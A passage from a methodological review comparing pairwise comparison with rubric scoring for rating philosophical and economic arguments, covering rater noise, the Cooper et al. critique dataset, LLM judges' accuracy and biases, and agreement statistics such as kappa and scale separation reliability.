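Suppose a rater scores arguments A and B separately, and each score contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then has variance 2σ². The *information* in an observation is a statistical measure of how much we can learn from it. For a measurement like this, it is 1 divided by the variance, or 1/(2σ²).

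Now suppose the rater compares A and B directly. The rater senses the difference in quality, d, with noise τ, but reports only which argument is better. Under Thurstone's model, the probability P of preferring A is the area under the normal curve to the left of d/τ. If φ is the height of the curve at that point, the information in the verdict is

I = φ² / [τ² P(1 − P)]

When the arguments are equally good, φ is 1/√(2π) and P is ½, so

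I = (1/2π) / (τ²/4) = (2/π) / τ² ≈ 0.64/τ²

A rater who could report the difference they sensed would provide information equal to 1/τ², so a yes-or-no verdict keeps about 64 per cent of the information. (Pollitt's figure for lopsided pairs is also 64 per cent, but only by coincidence.) The share falls to 49 per cent when raters pick the better argument 80 per cent of the time.

One comparison matches two scores when 0.64/τ² = 1/(2σ²), which gives

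τ = 0.80 × √2σ

The noise in a comparison therefore has to be at least a fifth lower than the noise in the difference between two separate scores. If each score has noise of 0.20, their difference has noise of 0.28, so the comparison's noise has to be 0.23 or less. In practice this is a small improvement, because if separate scores put a close pair in the right order 60 per cent of the time, comparisons would have to do so about 62 per cent of the time. The lawyers' comparisons easily met this requirement on the original texts, though length may explain much of that.

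If different raters score A and B, differences in their severity add noise, so a comparison can be less precise and still break even. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the difference between the scores rises to 2(σ² + s²). With σ = 0.20 and s = 0.15, a comparison breaks even at a noise of 0.28, the same as the noise in the difference between two scores from one rater. If one rater scores both arguments, or a correction removes the differences in severity, the comparison again has to cut that noise by a fifth to break even.

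If comparing two arguments takes half as long as scoring both, a researcher can collect two comparisons in the time it takes to score the pair once. The comparisons can then be 13 per cent noisier than the difference between the scores and still do as well.

Scores have a further advantage when researchers want to rank a whole set, because one score helps to place an argument against all the others. With well-mixed pairs, *m* scores per argument give the difference between two arguments a variance of 2σ²/m. With *k* comparisons per argument, the variance is about 2τ²/(0.64k). If comparing is no more accurate than scoring both arguments and subtracting, then τ² = 2σ², and the variances are equal when

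k = πm

So it takes about three comparisons per argument to match one score per argument, and more if many pairs are lopsided. In Walland and Benton's study, it took about 4, 8 and 10 comparisons per essay to match one, two and three levels-only scores, or 3.3 to 4 comparisons per score. This is roughly what the formula predicts if seeing two essays side by side adds little or no accuracy. The other exam studies give less precise rates, from 2.5 comparisons per mark in Ofqual's study to 6.7 in Benton and Gallacher's.

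Each comparison covers two arguments, so three comparisons per argument means about one and a half comparisons for every score. On the same assumptions, comparing saves time only if a comparison takes less than 64 per cent as long as a score. In Walland and Benton's study, a comparison took 41 per cent as long as a full mark but 117 per cent as long as a levels-only score. Comparing was roughly as fast as full marking but slower than levels-only scoring.

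### Seven tasks for crowd workers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed that error falls with the number of judgements in the same way whether raters compare or score. The better choice therefore depends on the noise in each judgement, not on how many items or judgements there are. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extended the result to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. They also found that accuracy depends on which pairs raters compare, because errors build up if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, or if a single comparison links two halves of the set.

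An order can't be turned back into scores, but Shah and colleagues point out that this makes scoring always better only if people compare two things by scoring both in their heads. To test this, they gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to either the comparing or the scoring version. They then converted the scores into pairwise verdicts and counted the errors.

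| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
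| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in every task. The improvement was very large for city distances but very small for taglines, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Judging taglines is the task most like judging arguments. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "errors" in those rows are disagreements between workers.

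Fewer errors per verdict didn't always produce better estimates. Shah and colleagues pooled five workers' answers in each format to estimate the true values for three of the tasks. Compared with scores, comparisons had about half the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330), somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and slightly more for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons still gave a better ranking in all three tasks.

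They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Researchers who study arguments could use pairs of arguments that experts have discussed and agreed how to rank.

### When comparing itself helps

Comparing seems to improve accuracy most when raters have no familiar scale, as with the piano notes. Exam markers have years of practice with a shared mark scheme, and for them the benefit of comparing seems to come mainly from the extra judgements. The lawyers' results fit either explanation, because better rubrics might have narrowed the gap.

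Philosophers and economists who score arguments for the first time also lack a practised scale, so comparing may help them more than it helps examiners. But the tagline result suggests the gain could be small when raters' main difficulty is deciding what counts as good.

Like philosophical and economic arguments, school essays have no answer key and need a skilled reader. The history answers are the closest match, because they weigh evidence and interpretations. But the English essays earn much of their credit for style, organisation and spelling. In *Compare the marking*, teachers who tried comparative judgement blamed some of their odd verdicts on having started with an analytical essay about *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. They thought general writing quality might be much easier to compare.

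Predictive value is also less suitable outside exams. It treats a student's other results as evidence about an essay, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure the student. But someone rating critiques of utilitarianism is judging each critique, and even a very good philosopher can write a bad critique.

The range of quality is also likely to differ. Exam essays come from students of widely varying ability, while critiques by experts or strong language models may be much closer in quality. If so, both formats would need more judgements than the exam studies suggest.

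When arguments are so long that reading takes nearly all the time, comparing two unfamiliar ones takes about twice as long as giving one a quick overall score. To rank a set as well as scoring does in the same time, comparison would then have to cut the noise by 44 per cent rather than by a fifth. None of the exam studies suggests an improvement that large. Raters who remember the arguments from earlier comparisons would need less time, so comparison is more promising for a small set that the same few people judge repeatedly.

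## Human ratings of philosophical and economic arguments

Experts have rated philosophical and economic arguments themselves, not just stand-ins such as legal memos and school essays, and they have almost always done so by giving scores. The fullest record for philosophy is the dataset by Cooper and colleagues that contains the is/ought example. The dataset is dated September 2025 and was posted in July 2026. In economics, experts mostly rate whole papers, which is a different task from judging an argument.

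### 951 critiques, mostly rated by one person

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 *positions*, texts that each defend a claim about ethics, decision theory, the mind, politics or the risks of AI. Cooper and colleagues took 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. The rest include philosophy coursework and texts written by language models.

Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To get these, Cooper and colleagues generated a large number of critiques, had their best LLM judges rate them all, and picked by hand from those the judges disagreed on most. They also kept some that the judges had rated highly, whether correctly or not. LLM judges therefore probably make more mistakes on this collection than on a random sample of critiques.

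Six people gave 1,458 ratings. Each rating has seven scores, one for overall quality and one for each of the six criteria described earlier, which include "dead weight" (padding) and "single issue". Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211, so for most critiques the reference judgement is one researcher's opinion.

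The scores aren't purely absolute, because raters normally saw all the critiques of a position one after another. A rater who had just given one objection 0.7 could score the next one relative to it.

### Why they rate critiques and not conclusions

Cooper and colleagues expect that people can agree about arguments without agreeing about conclusions. As support, they point to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments because philosophers have settled few of their big debates. They expect even more agreement if raters know exactly what an argument is responding to.

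One example shows how much a critique's centrality depends on the position it addresses. Suppose the position is only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, and a critic replies that the single transferable vote is more likely to elect extremists. That would be a sensible objection to adopting the system, but the critique gets 0 for centrality because the position is only about tactical voting.

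Other rules in the rubric deal with questions on which raters might otherwise each follow their own policy:

- If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.
- A critique gets no credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account. "Policy X could have other downsides" is worth 0 for strength, because everyone knows that policies can have downsides.
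- An objection doesn't lose credit for being familiar. Raters imagine a reader who found the position convincing and hasn't yet thought of any objections.

Rules like these can't entirely stop raters from judging conclusions. If a position depends on the claim that God exists and the critique simply argues that he doesn't, raters can't score the critique without taking a view on whether God exists.

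### Why strength and centrality work only as a product

The rubric defines centrality and strength by how much a reader's confidence should fall. Suppose someone argues for Z on the grounds that either X or Y alone would establish it. X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. If X turned out to be false, the chance of Z would drop to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique succeeds completely, its strength is 1 and the product of the two scores is 1/3.

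Suppose another critique attacks both X and Y but refutes only X. Its centrality is 1 because Z would have no support left if both claims were false. Its strength is 1/3 because it does only a third of the damage it would do if both attacks succeeded. The product is again 1/3, which is correct because adding a failed attack on Y doesn't help or hurt the position.

The split between the centrality and strength scores is often arbitrary. Suppose a critic correctly says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a certain test, but wrongly calls the test vital. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, and strong but peripheral if its target is the claim that approval voting passes the test. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about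 either score separately.

Four raters scored a real critique of approval voting. The position under critique was that voters could express their preferences honestly without thinking strategically. The critic replied that a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C still has to think strategically about whether to vote for B as well as A.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
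|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden divided the credit very differently but reached almost the same product. Across all the ratings, the highest product is 1.6 times the lowest, which is close to the ratio of 1.7 for strength. The products look much closer together than the strength scores partly because multiplying fractions gives smaller numbers. So using the product removes disagreement about how to divide the credit, but raters still disagree about how much credit the critique deserves.

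Raters found strength hardest to score between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in that range, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason. When one rater gave 0.01 and another gave 0.1, it was usually for a reason, such as reading the critique differently. This makes sense, because raters can say what it means for a critique to fail or succeed completely, but they have no obvious unit for partial success.

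### From scores to a ranking loss

Cooper and colleagues check LLM judges partly by whether they put critiques in the right order. No human rater chose between two critiques for this purpose. The "correct" order comes from the human overall scores, in four steps:

1. Take every pair of critiques of the same position.
2. If the judge orders a pair the same way as the human, the loss is 0. If it reverses the order, the loss is the gap between the two human scores. If it gives both critiques the same score, the loss is half the gap.
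3. Average the losses over all the pairs for that position.
4. Average the results over all positions.

Suppose a human scores three critiques 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25. A judge that swaps the last two has a loss of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A judge that swaps the first two has a loss of 0.60/3, or 0.20. Each judge orders one of the three pairs wrongly, but the second judge's loss is 12 times as large.

A judge that guessed at random had a loss of 0.173. Guessing puts half of the pairs in the wrong order, so the average gap between two critiques of the same position must be about 0.35. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had a loss of 0.080. In effect, the pairs it put in the wrong order made up about 23 per cent of the total gap, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

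The ranking loss doesn't penalise a judge for being too generous or too harsh overall. That matters because only a few of the leading models had a smaller squared error than a judge would get by giving every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. But the ranking loss can use only positions with at least two critiques, which excludes 163 of the 442 positions. It also treats a gap of 0.09 in the middle of the scale the same as one near the end, although the raters trust small gaps more near the ends.

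Most importantly, the ranking loss doesn't penalize bad calibration. Claude Opus 4 rated the belief critique 0.9 on the grounds that a premise about somebody's moral belief "smuggles in" an "ought". If it had rated the truth critique 0.95, its ranking loss for the pair would have been 0.

Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which compares the scores directly. If Δ is the difference between the judge's score and the human's, ignoring its sign, then

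loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

For the belief critique, Emery Cooper gave 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness, while Claude gave 0.9, 0.9 and 1. They agreed on everything else, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, one of Claude's worst on the dataset. When a human gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the measure uses only clarity and overall quality, because the other scores mean little if the rater couldn't understand the critique.

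### The rating test

To see how far raters agreed, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques from a set of 52, which addressed 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, and the other two rated 43 and 23. They first worked without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and revised their scores. They agreed to change a score only if an argument persuaded them, not because they were outnumbered.

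The table shows how far each rater was from the group's final average, using the direct measure above:

| Scores | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The raters' scores were closer to the final average after the discussion, but the discussion may not have caused most of the improvement. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Emery Cooper rechecked nearly all of her own, which reduced their distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. This was at least 70 per cent of her total improvement. She could look at LLM judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. If other raters are like her, improving scores through a second reading takes much less effort than doing so through a meeting.

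The agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence than it looks. Raters who talk for hours can converge because one of them is persuasive, and the average includes each rater's own scores, which inflates their agreement with it. The scores from before the discussion better indicate what a new panel would produce.

The raters seem to have agreed much better about order than about exact scores. Even before the discussion, their ranking losses against the final average were 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. These figures are very uncertain because the sample is so small (GPT-5's has a margin of ±0.07), but they suggest that many of the disagreements didn't affect which critique ranked higher.

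After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Three remained, one about what a text meant, one about an intuition, and one about whether a position already accounted for the critic's point.

### Misreadings and real disagreements

Some of the initial disagreements came from simple mistakes. For example, raters had to estimate what share of a critique was true, and they often misjudged it. They usually resolved these disagreements quickly.

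Disagreements about meaning were more common and harder to resolve. The raters even debated the main conclusion of a blog post that one of them, Oesterheld, had written. The answer affected the centrality of a critique that attacked an assumption near the start of the post. Critiques by language models sometimes include a good point followed by a sentence that shows a misunderstanding of it, and raters disagreed about how much credit such a point deserves. In the dispute that discussion did not resolve, raters still found each other's readings implausible.

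Other disagreements were about the standard to apply. One position in the dataset is that selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person. Many people find that view attractive, but philosophers know of serious objections to it. Raters who understand both texts can still disagree about whether to score the critique at face value or mark it down for objections that appear in neither text.

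Another example is the dispute over a position that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave similar scores for correctness (0.75 to 0.87), but their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether someone who proposes relocating households must already have considered that right and decided to override it.

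The clearest case of real philosophical disagreement is the dispute about an intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critic imagines two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed at birth, and finds it odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.30 for strength, while the other three raters gave it 0.70 to 0.83. The same split appeared in correctness, where Cooper gave it 0.34 and the others gave it 0.90 to 0.95, because the critique partly claims that the case is counterintuitive. A single disagreement therefore affected several scores, and treating those scores as independent would overstate the evidence.

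Cooper and colleagues found that intuitions caused far less disagreement than interpretation did. They acknowledge that different raters might have given a different result. This seems a serious possibility, since all six raters were colleagues or close collaborators. A panel of utilitarians and Kantians might disagree about intuitions much more often.

Researchers can separate these causes by having each rater write down, before scoring, what the position concludes and which claim the critique attacks. If the raters' answers differ, they are scoring different arguments, and researchers should clarify the text or drop it. If the answers match, researchers can ask whether the raters assumed different background knowledge, and add a rule if they did. If the raters still disagree, researchers should report the individual scores. The average of 0.63 for the critique about freedom hides a split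 between one rater who thought it fairly weak and three who thought it good.

### The dataset in 2026

The 2025 model results are now mainly of historical interest. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Other researchers already use LMCA to test models. For example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to check whether training models to avoid risk had damaged their reasoning, and found little change.

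According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's score on LMCA is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human ratings. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If that is right, about 72 per cent of the variation in the human averages (0.85 squared) reflects real differences in quality, and the rest is noise. In August 2026 the best models were well below 85, and Cooper and colleagues expected them to approach it in about a year.

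*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives newer figures for the ranking loss. Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050 on a small test, compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, although the two tests may not have used the same critiques. Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, had a loss of about 0.10.

Qwen's mistakes show how style can mislead a judge. Of the critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of those written by language models and 10 per cent of those written by people. Part of the difference may arise because Cooper and colleagues deliberately kept some model-written critiques that LLM judges had overrated. After training on a few hundred of the human ratings, Qwen gave none of these bad critiques 0.9 or more. It kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise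 particular phrases.

A judge could still do well on LMCA by recognizing who wrote a critique instead of assessing its quality. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote are nearly always strong, while long critiques by models are often weak. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had.

### Economists rate whole papers

The nearest equivalent in economics comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. Its *Guidelines for evaluators* list nine ratings for each paper. Seven are percentile ratings of overall quality, claims and evidence, methods, contribution to knowledge, logic and communication, openness, and relevance to global priorities. The other two concern the level of journal that would suit the paper.

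A percentile score rates a paper by comparing it with others. According to The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, a score of 70 means that the paper is better than 70 per cent of the serious research in its area that the evaluator has come across in the past three years. This gives the number a clearer meaning than a score of 0.7 on most rubrics. But two evaluators have read different papers, so one may give 70 and the other 55 without disagreeing about the paper itself.

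Evaluators also give a 90 per cent credible interval, a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true percentile. A researcher can use these intervals to work out how confident an evaluator would be in a comparison, which the scores alone don't show. Suppose an evaluator gives one paper 70, with an interval from 55 to 85, and another 60, with an interval from 40 to 80. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, each interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the standard deviations are 9.1 and 12.2. If the errors are also independent, the difference of 10 points has a standard deviation of √(9.1² + 12.2²), or 15.2, and the chance that the first paper is better is about 74 per cent.

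In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Pro rate papers on the same seven percentile scales and compared its ratings with those of the paid experts. They treat the experts' ratings as a good but noisy reference, not as the truth. The Unjournal's *LLM vs. Human Ratings*, an earlier draft of the analysis, separates the correlation between the two sets of scores from the average gap between them, because the correlation can be high even when calibration is poor.

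Other researchers test models against a paper's later success. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests whether GPT-4o's scores for 276 papers from 2024 finance conferences predict which ones appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. The researchers excluded papers whose journal the model could name from memory. Publication is easy to observe, but like the outcome of a lawsuit, it depends on more than quality. Editors, fashion and timing also affect it, and it doesn't show which of a paper's arguments are weak.

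Reputation can also affect the ratings directly. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) randomly attached different authors and universities to more than 1,000 economics papers and had four language models rate them. Adding a prominent male economist's name raised GPT's rating by 0.39 points, compared with a 1.19-point gap between the baseline group and lower-scoring papers from outside the ranked journals. Adding the name had almost no effect on Claude's ratings. These models are old, but the experiment is a good reason to hide names from both human and AI judges.

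Only two of The Unjournal's seven percentile scales, "claims and evidence" and "logic and communication", are mainly about whether the reasoning holds up. A paper on the minimum wage could earn a high overall percentile for its new data and important topic, even if it carelessly infers "low-paid workers were better off" from "employment did not fall". To judge that inference, a rater needs only the claim, the relevant evidence and an objection, such as that employers may have cut hours instead of jobs. The rater can then score the objection for centrality and strength, as with a philosophical critique. Unjournal evaluators' detailed comments could supply many such objections.

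### A tournament of economics papers

The closest thing to a test of both formats in economics used a language model as the judge. The APE project at the University of Zurich has used AI systems to write complete economics papers, and runs a tournament between these and published papers by people. In each match, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares two papers on novelty, policy relevance, execution, scope and how they identify causes. The human papers win 82.9 per cent of their matches against AI papers.

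In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) had the same model individually score 912 AI papers and 41 human papers from two leading journals. The rubric had six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, with causal identification given the most weight (25 per cent). The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations.

If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations means that a random human paper outscores a random AI paper about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent in the tournament. This difference could come entirely from what Gemini was judging, rather than from comparison being the more sensitive format. Li's rubric deliberately left out the quality of the research idea, while the tournament included novelty and policy relevance. No economist's verdict is available to show which figure is more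 accurate.

Li scored ideas separately by giving short summaries of the papers to two models trained on past publication decisions. The gap between the human and AI papers on this measure was 2.23 standard deviations, and Li concludes that ideas account for about 71 per cent of the overall difference. That share is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps, so it assumes that a standard deviation represents the same difference in quality on both scales.

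The idea scores are also suspect because the models learned what counts as a good idea from the prestige of the journal that published it, and every human paper in the sample came from a prestigious journal. The scores may also be too high. One of the two models put 30 of the 41 human papers in the top category, but only 9 came from the *American Economic Review*, which belongs in that category by Li's definition. The other 32 came from a journal that belongs in the second category.

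### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have had people judge the same philosophical or economic arguments using both pairwise comparison and rubric scoring. The closest study with expert raters is *JudgmentBench*, which compared the two formats on legal work. Any recommendation for philosophers or economists therefore relies on analogies with lawyers, examiners and crowd workers.

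The philosophical disagreements suggest where comparison could help. If both critiques in a pair ignore well-known replies, a rater's strictness about that omission cancels out, but a reaction to one critique's thought experiment doesn't. A rater who mistakes the position's conclusion may still prefer the better critique, or may prefer the one that argues against the wrong conclusion.

Pairwise comparison probably can't improve much on scores when one critique is clearly better, because the raters in Cooper and colleagues' test already agreed well on the order of the critiques before any discussion. It is more promising for pairs of middling critiques, where raters struggle to turn an impression into a number and a direct choice would spare them that step. But they may choose between such critiques more or less at random, and a forced choice would hide that they saw no real difference.

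Cooper and colleagues' 52 test critiques would be a good starting point for a study comparing the two formats. They make at least 47 pairs of critiques of the same position, and each critique has an average score from several people, who rated it after long discussion. New raters could compare the critiques in some pairs and score those in others, while the researchers record how long each judgement takes. With so few pairs, the study could detect only a large difference between the formats. The researchers would also need to include enough pairs in which the weaker critique is longer, to avoid the problem with the lawyers' original comparisons.

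## How rater agreement differs between the formats

Researchers can't use the usual agreement statistics to compare the two formats fairly, even when the same people judge the same arguments in both. They report one kind of statistic for scores and another for comparisons, and a value of 0.85 on one doesn't represent the same level of agreement as 0.85 on the other.

### What each statistic counts as error

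*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It treats all mismatches alike, so 6 against 7 counts the same as 1 against 10. It also counts matches that happen by chance. If two raters each call 90 per cent of arguments sound, they will match on 82 per cent of them even if they decide at random.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. If two raters match on a share p_o of the items, and would match on a share p_e by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

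κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If those two raters match on 85 per cent of the arguments, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.17. Ordinary kappa penalises all disagreements equally, but weighted kappa penalises small ones less.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters. It compares the typical disagreement about one item, D_o, with the typical difference between any two scores in the data, D_e:

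α = 1 − D_o/D_e

With Krippendorff's alpha, the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, and for numerical scores the usual choice is the squared difference between them. If one rater scores more harshly than another, alpha counts the difference as disagreement.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The absolute-agreement version treats differences in rater severity as error, while the consistency version excludes them. Papers don't always specify which version they used.

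*Scale separation reliability*, the usual figure for comparisons, doesn't measure agreement between individual raters at all. If V is the variance of the final scores and E is the average squared standard error of a score, then

SSR = (V − E)/V

Only statistical uncertainty in the final scores counts as error here.

### Two pairs of raters

Suppose one rater gives five arguments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and a more generous colleague gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They never give the same argument the same score, but they would agree on which argument is better in all ten pairs.

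Suppose two other raters score four good arguments from 0 to 1. One gives 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, and the other gives 0.64, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62. Their scores for each argument are within 0.05 of each other, but they order only three of the six pairs the same way, as many as we would expect by chance.

| Statistic | One point apart | Nearly equal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, as a share of the scale | 10% | 3% |
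| Identical scores | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on pairs | 100% | 50% |

Both raters may be right that the four arguments are about equally good, so the low agreement figures for these arguments don't show that the raters are bad.

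If the researcher adds one terrible argument, which the raters score 0.10 and 0.12, the consistency correlation jumps from 0 to 0.99, even though the raters' opinions of the other four arguments haven't changed. Agreement on pairs rises from 50 to 70 per cent, because everyone ranks the terrible argument last. It would be 100 per cent if the researcher used only the four pairs that include that argument.

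An agreement figure therefore depends partly on which items or pairs the researcher chose. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, a study of comparative judgement (CJ) of language learners' essays, likewise points out that a wide range of ability makes judges agree more and so raises reliability. Researchers who report agreement on pairs should also report how far apart in quality the paired arguments were, or at least how they picked the pairs.

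### Six figures for the same exam grades

Agreement figures can vary just as widely with real grades. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) tested adaptive comparison on 107 exam papers from two third-year law courses at a Norwegian university. Examiners had already graded the papers from A to F. Nine examiners then made 90 comparisons each, so each paper was compared about 15 times. The course coordinators turned the rankings into grades by choosing cut-off points, without looking at the original grades.

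Scale separation reliability was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law. The table shows how well the new grades matched the old ones. The unweighted kappas and the figures for pairs were calculated from the study's tables comparing old and new grades.

| Measure | Climate law (59 papers) | Tax law (48 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 49% | 42% |
| Same or adjacent grade | 97% | 92% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.35 | 0.20 |
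| Kappa, linear weights | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Same order, among pairs with different grades both times | 93% | 88% |

A two-grade mismatch counts twice as much as a one-grade mismatch with linear weights and four times as much with quadratic weights. Most of the mismatches here were by a single grade, so the weighted kappas are much higher than the unweighted kappas.

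Agreement for climate law can correctly be reported as either 93 per cent or 49 per cent. The 49 per cent is more relevant to a student whose grade matters. The 93 per cent is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether the two methods rank papers similarly, but it leaves out the 35 per cent of pairs in which at least one method gave both papers the same grade.

Some of the mismatch comes from the grade cut-offs rather than from how the examiners judged the papers. The coordinators found several cut-offs ambiguous, and the tax law coordinator spent nearly ten hours setting them. In climate law, 32 per cent of papers went up a grade or more and 19 per cent went down, a net rise of 14 points. Moving every cut-off by two places in the ranking would have produced a net fall of 2 points or a net rise of 25, depending on the direction. The original grades were also uncertain, since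 a single examiner had normally set each one.

### Why a reliable scale can come from unreliable verdicts

Scale separation reliability can be high even when two judges often disagree about a pair, because judges' errors partly cancel out over many verdicts.

Suppose the true Bradley–Terry values of a set of arguments are normally distributed with a variance of 2.5, and raters compare each argument with 15 random opponents. The average squared standard error is about 0.47, which brings the variance of the final scores to about 2.97 and gives a reliability of 2.5/2.97, or 0.84. Under the same assumptions, two raters who see the same random pair agree only 72 per cent of the time.

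More comparisons would raise the reliability of 0.84 but would not change the 72 per cent. A 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert, Bouwer, Donche and De Maeyer, which Egelandsdal and Færstad cite, found that a reliability above 0.70 requires 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and 0.90 requires 25 to 37. A reliability figure therefore means little without the number of comparisons per text.

*Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts*, a Flemish study by Landrieu and colleagues, rated the same student essays in three ways. Its reliability figures for pairwise comparisons and general impressions are easy to misread because they rest on different numbers of judgments per essay. The reliability of 0.83 for pairwise comparisons describes a scale built from the verdicts of 132 university students, with each essay compared 16.6 times on average. The intraclass correlation of 0.48 for general impressions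 comes from two people's scores for 31 essays.

The *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates what would happen if more people gave scores. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, then the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If 0.48 is the reliability of a single rater's scores, averaging five raters would raise it to 2.40/2.92, or 0.82. Five quick scores per essay would then be about as reliable as 16.6 comparisons per essay, or 3.3 comparisons per score. This is close to the break-even formula's prediction of about three for raters who gain nothing from seeing two texts side by side. The match could be partly luck, because the scorers and judges were different people and the sample was only 31 essays.

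Pooled scores can also have a separation reliability. In the study of language learners' essays, three raters scored each text with a rubric, and the resulting scale had a separation reliability of 0.94. Unlike the 0.48, that figure can fairly be compared with a reliability from pairwise comparisons.

Low reliability also limits the correlation that can be observed between two formats. If one set of scores has a reliability of 0.48 and the other 0.83, their correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.48 × 0.83), or 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same quality. Landrieu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by that maximum, but still found only low to moderate agreement between the three methods.

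### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Bramley's simulations suggested that adaptive pairing inflates reliability. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) tested this on real essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. But the adaptive scores had no more predictive value than the scores from random pairs, so the extra reliability seems to have been spurious.

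An extreme case shows the cause. Suppose 100 essays are equally good and judges choose between them by tossing a coin. In the first round, 50 essays win and 50 lose. After that, the software pairs essays only within each group, so the only comparisons between the groups are the 50 that the winners won. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the winners far higher scores, and no later comparison can correct the error.

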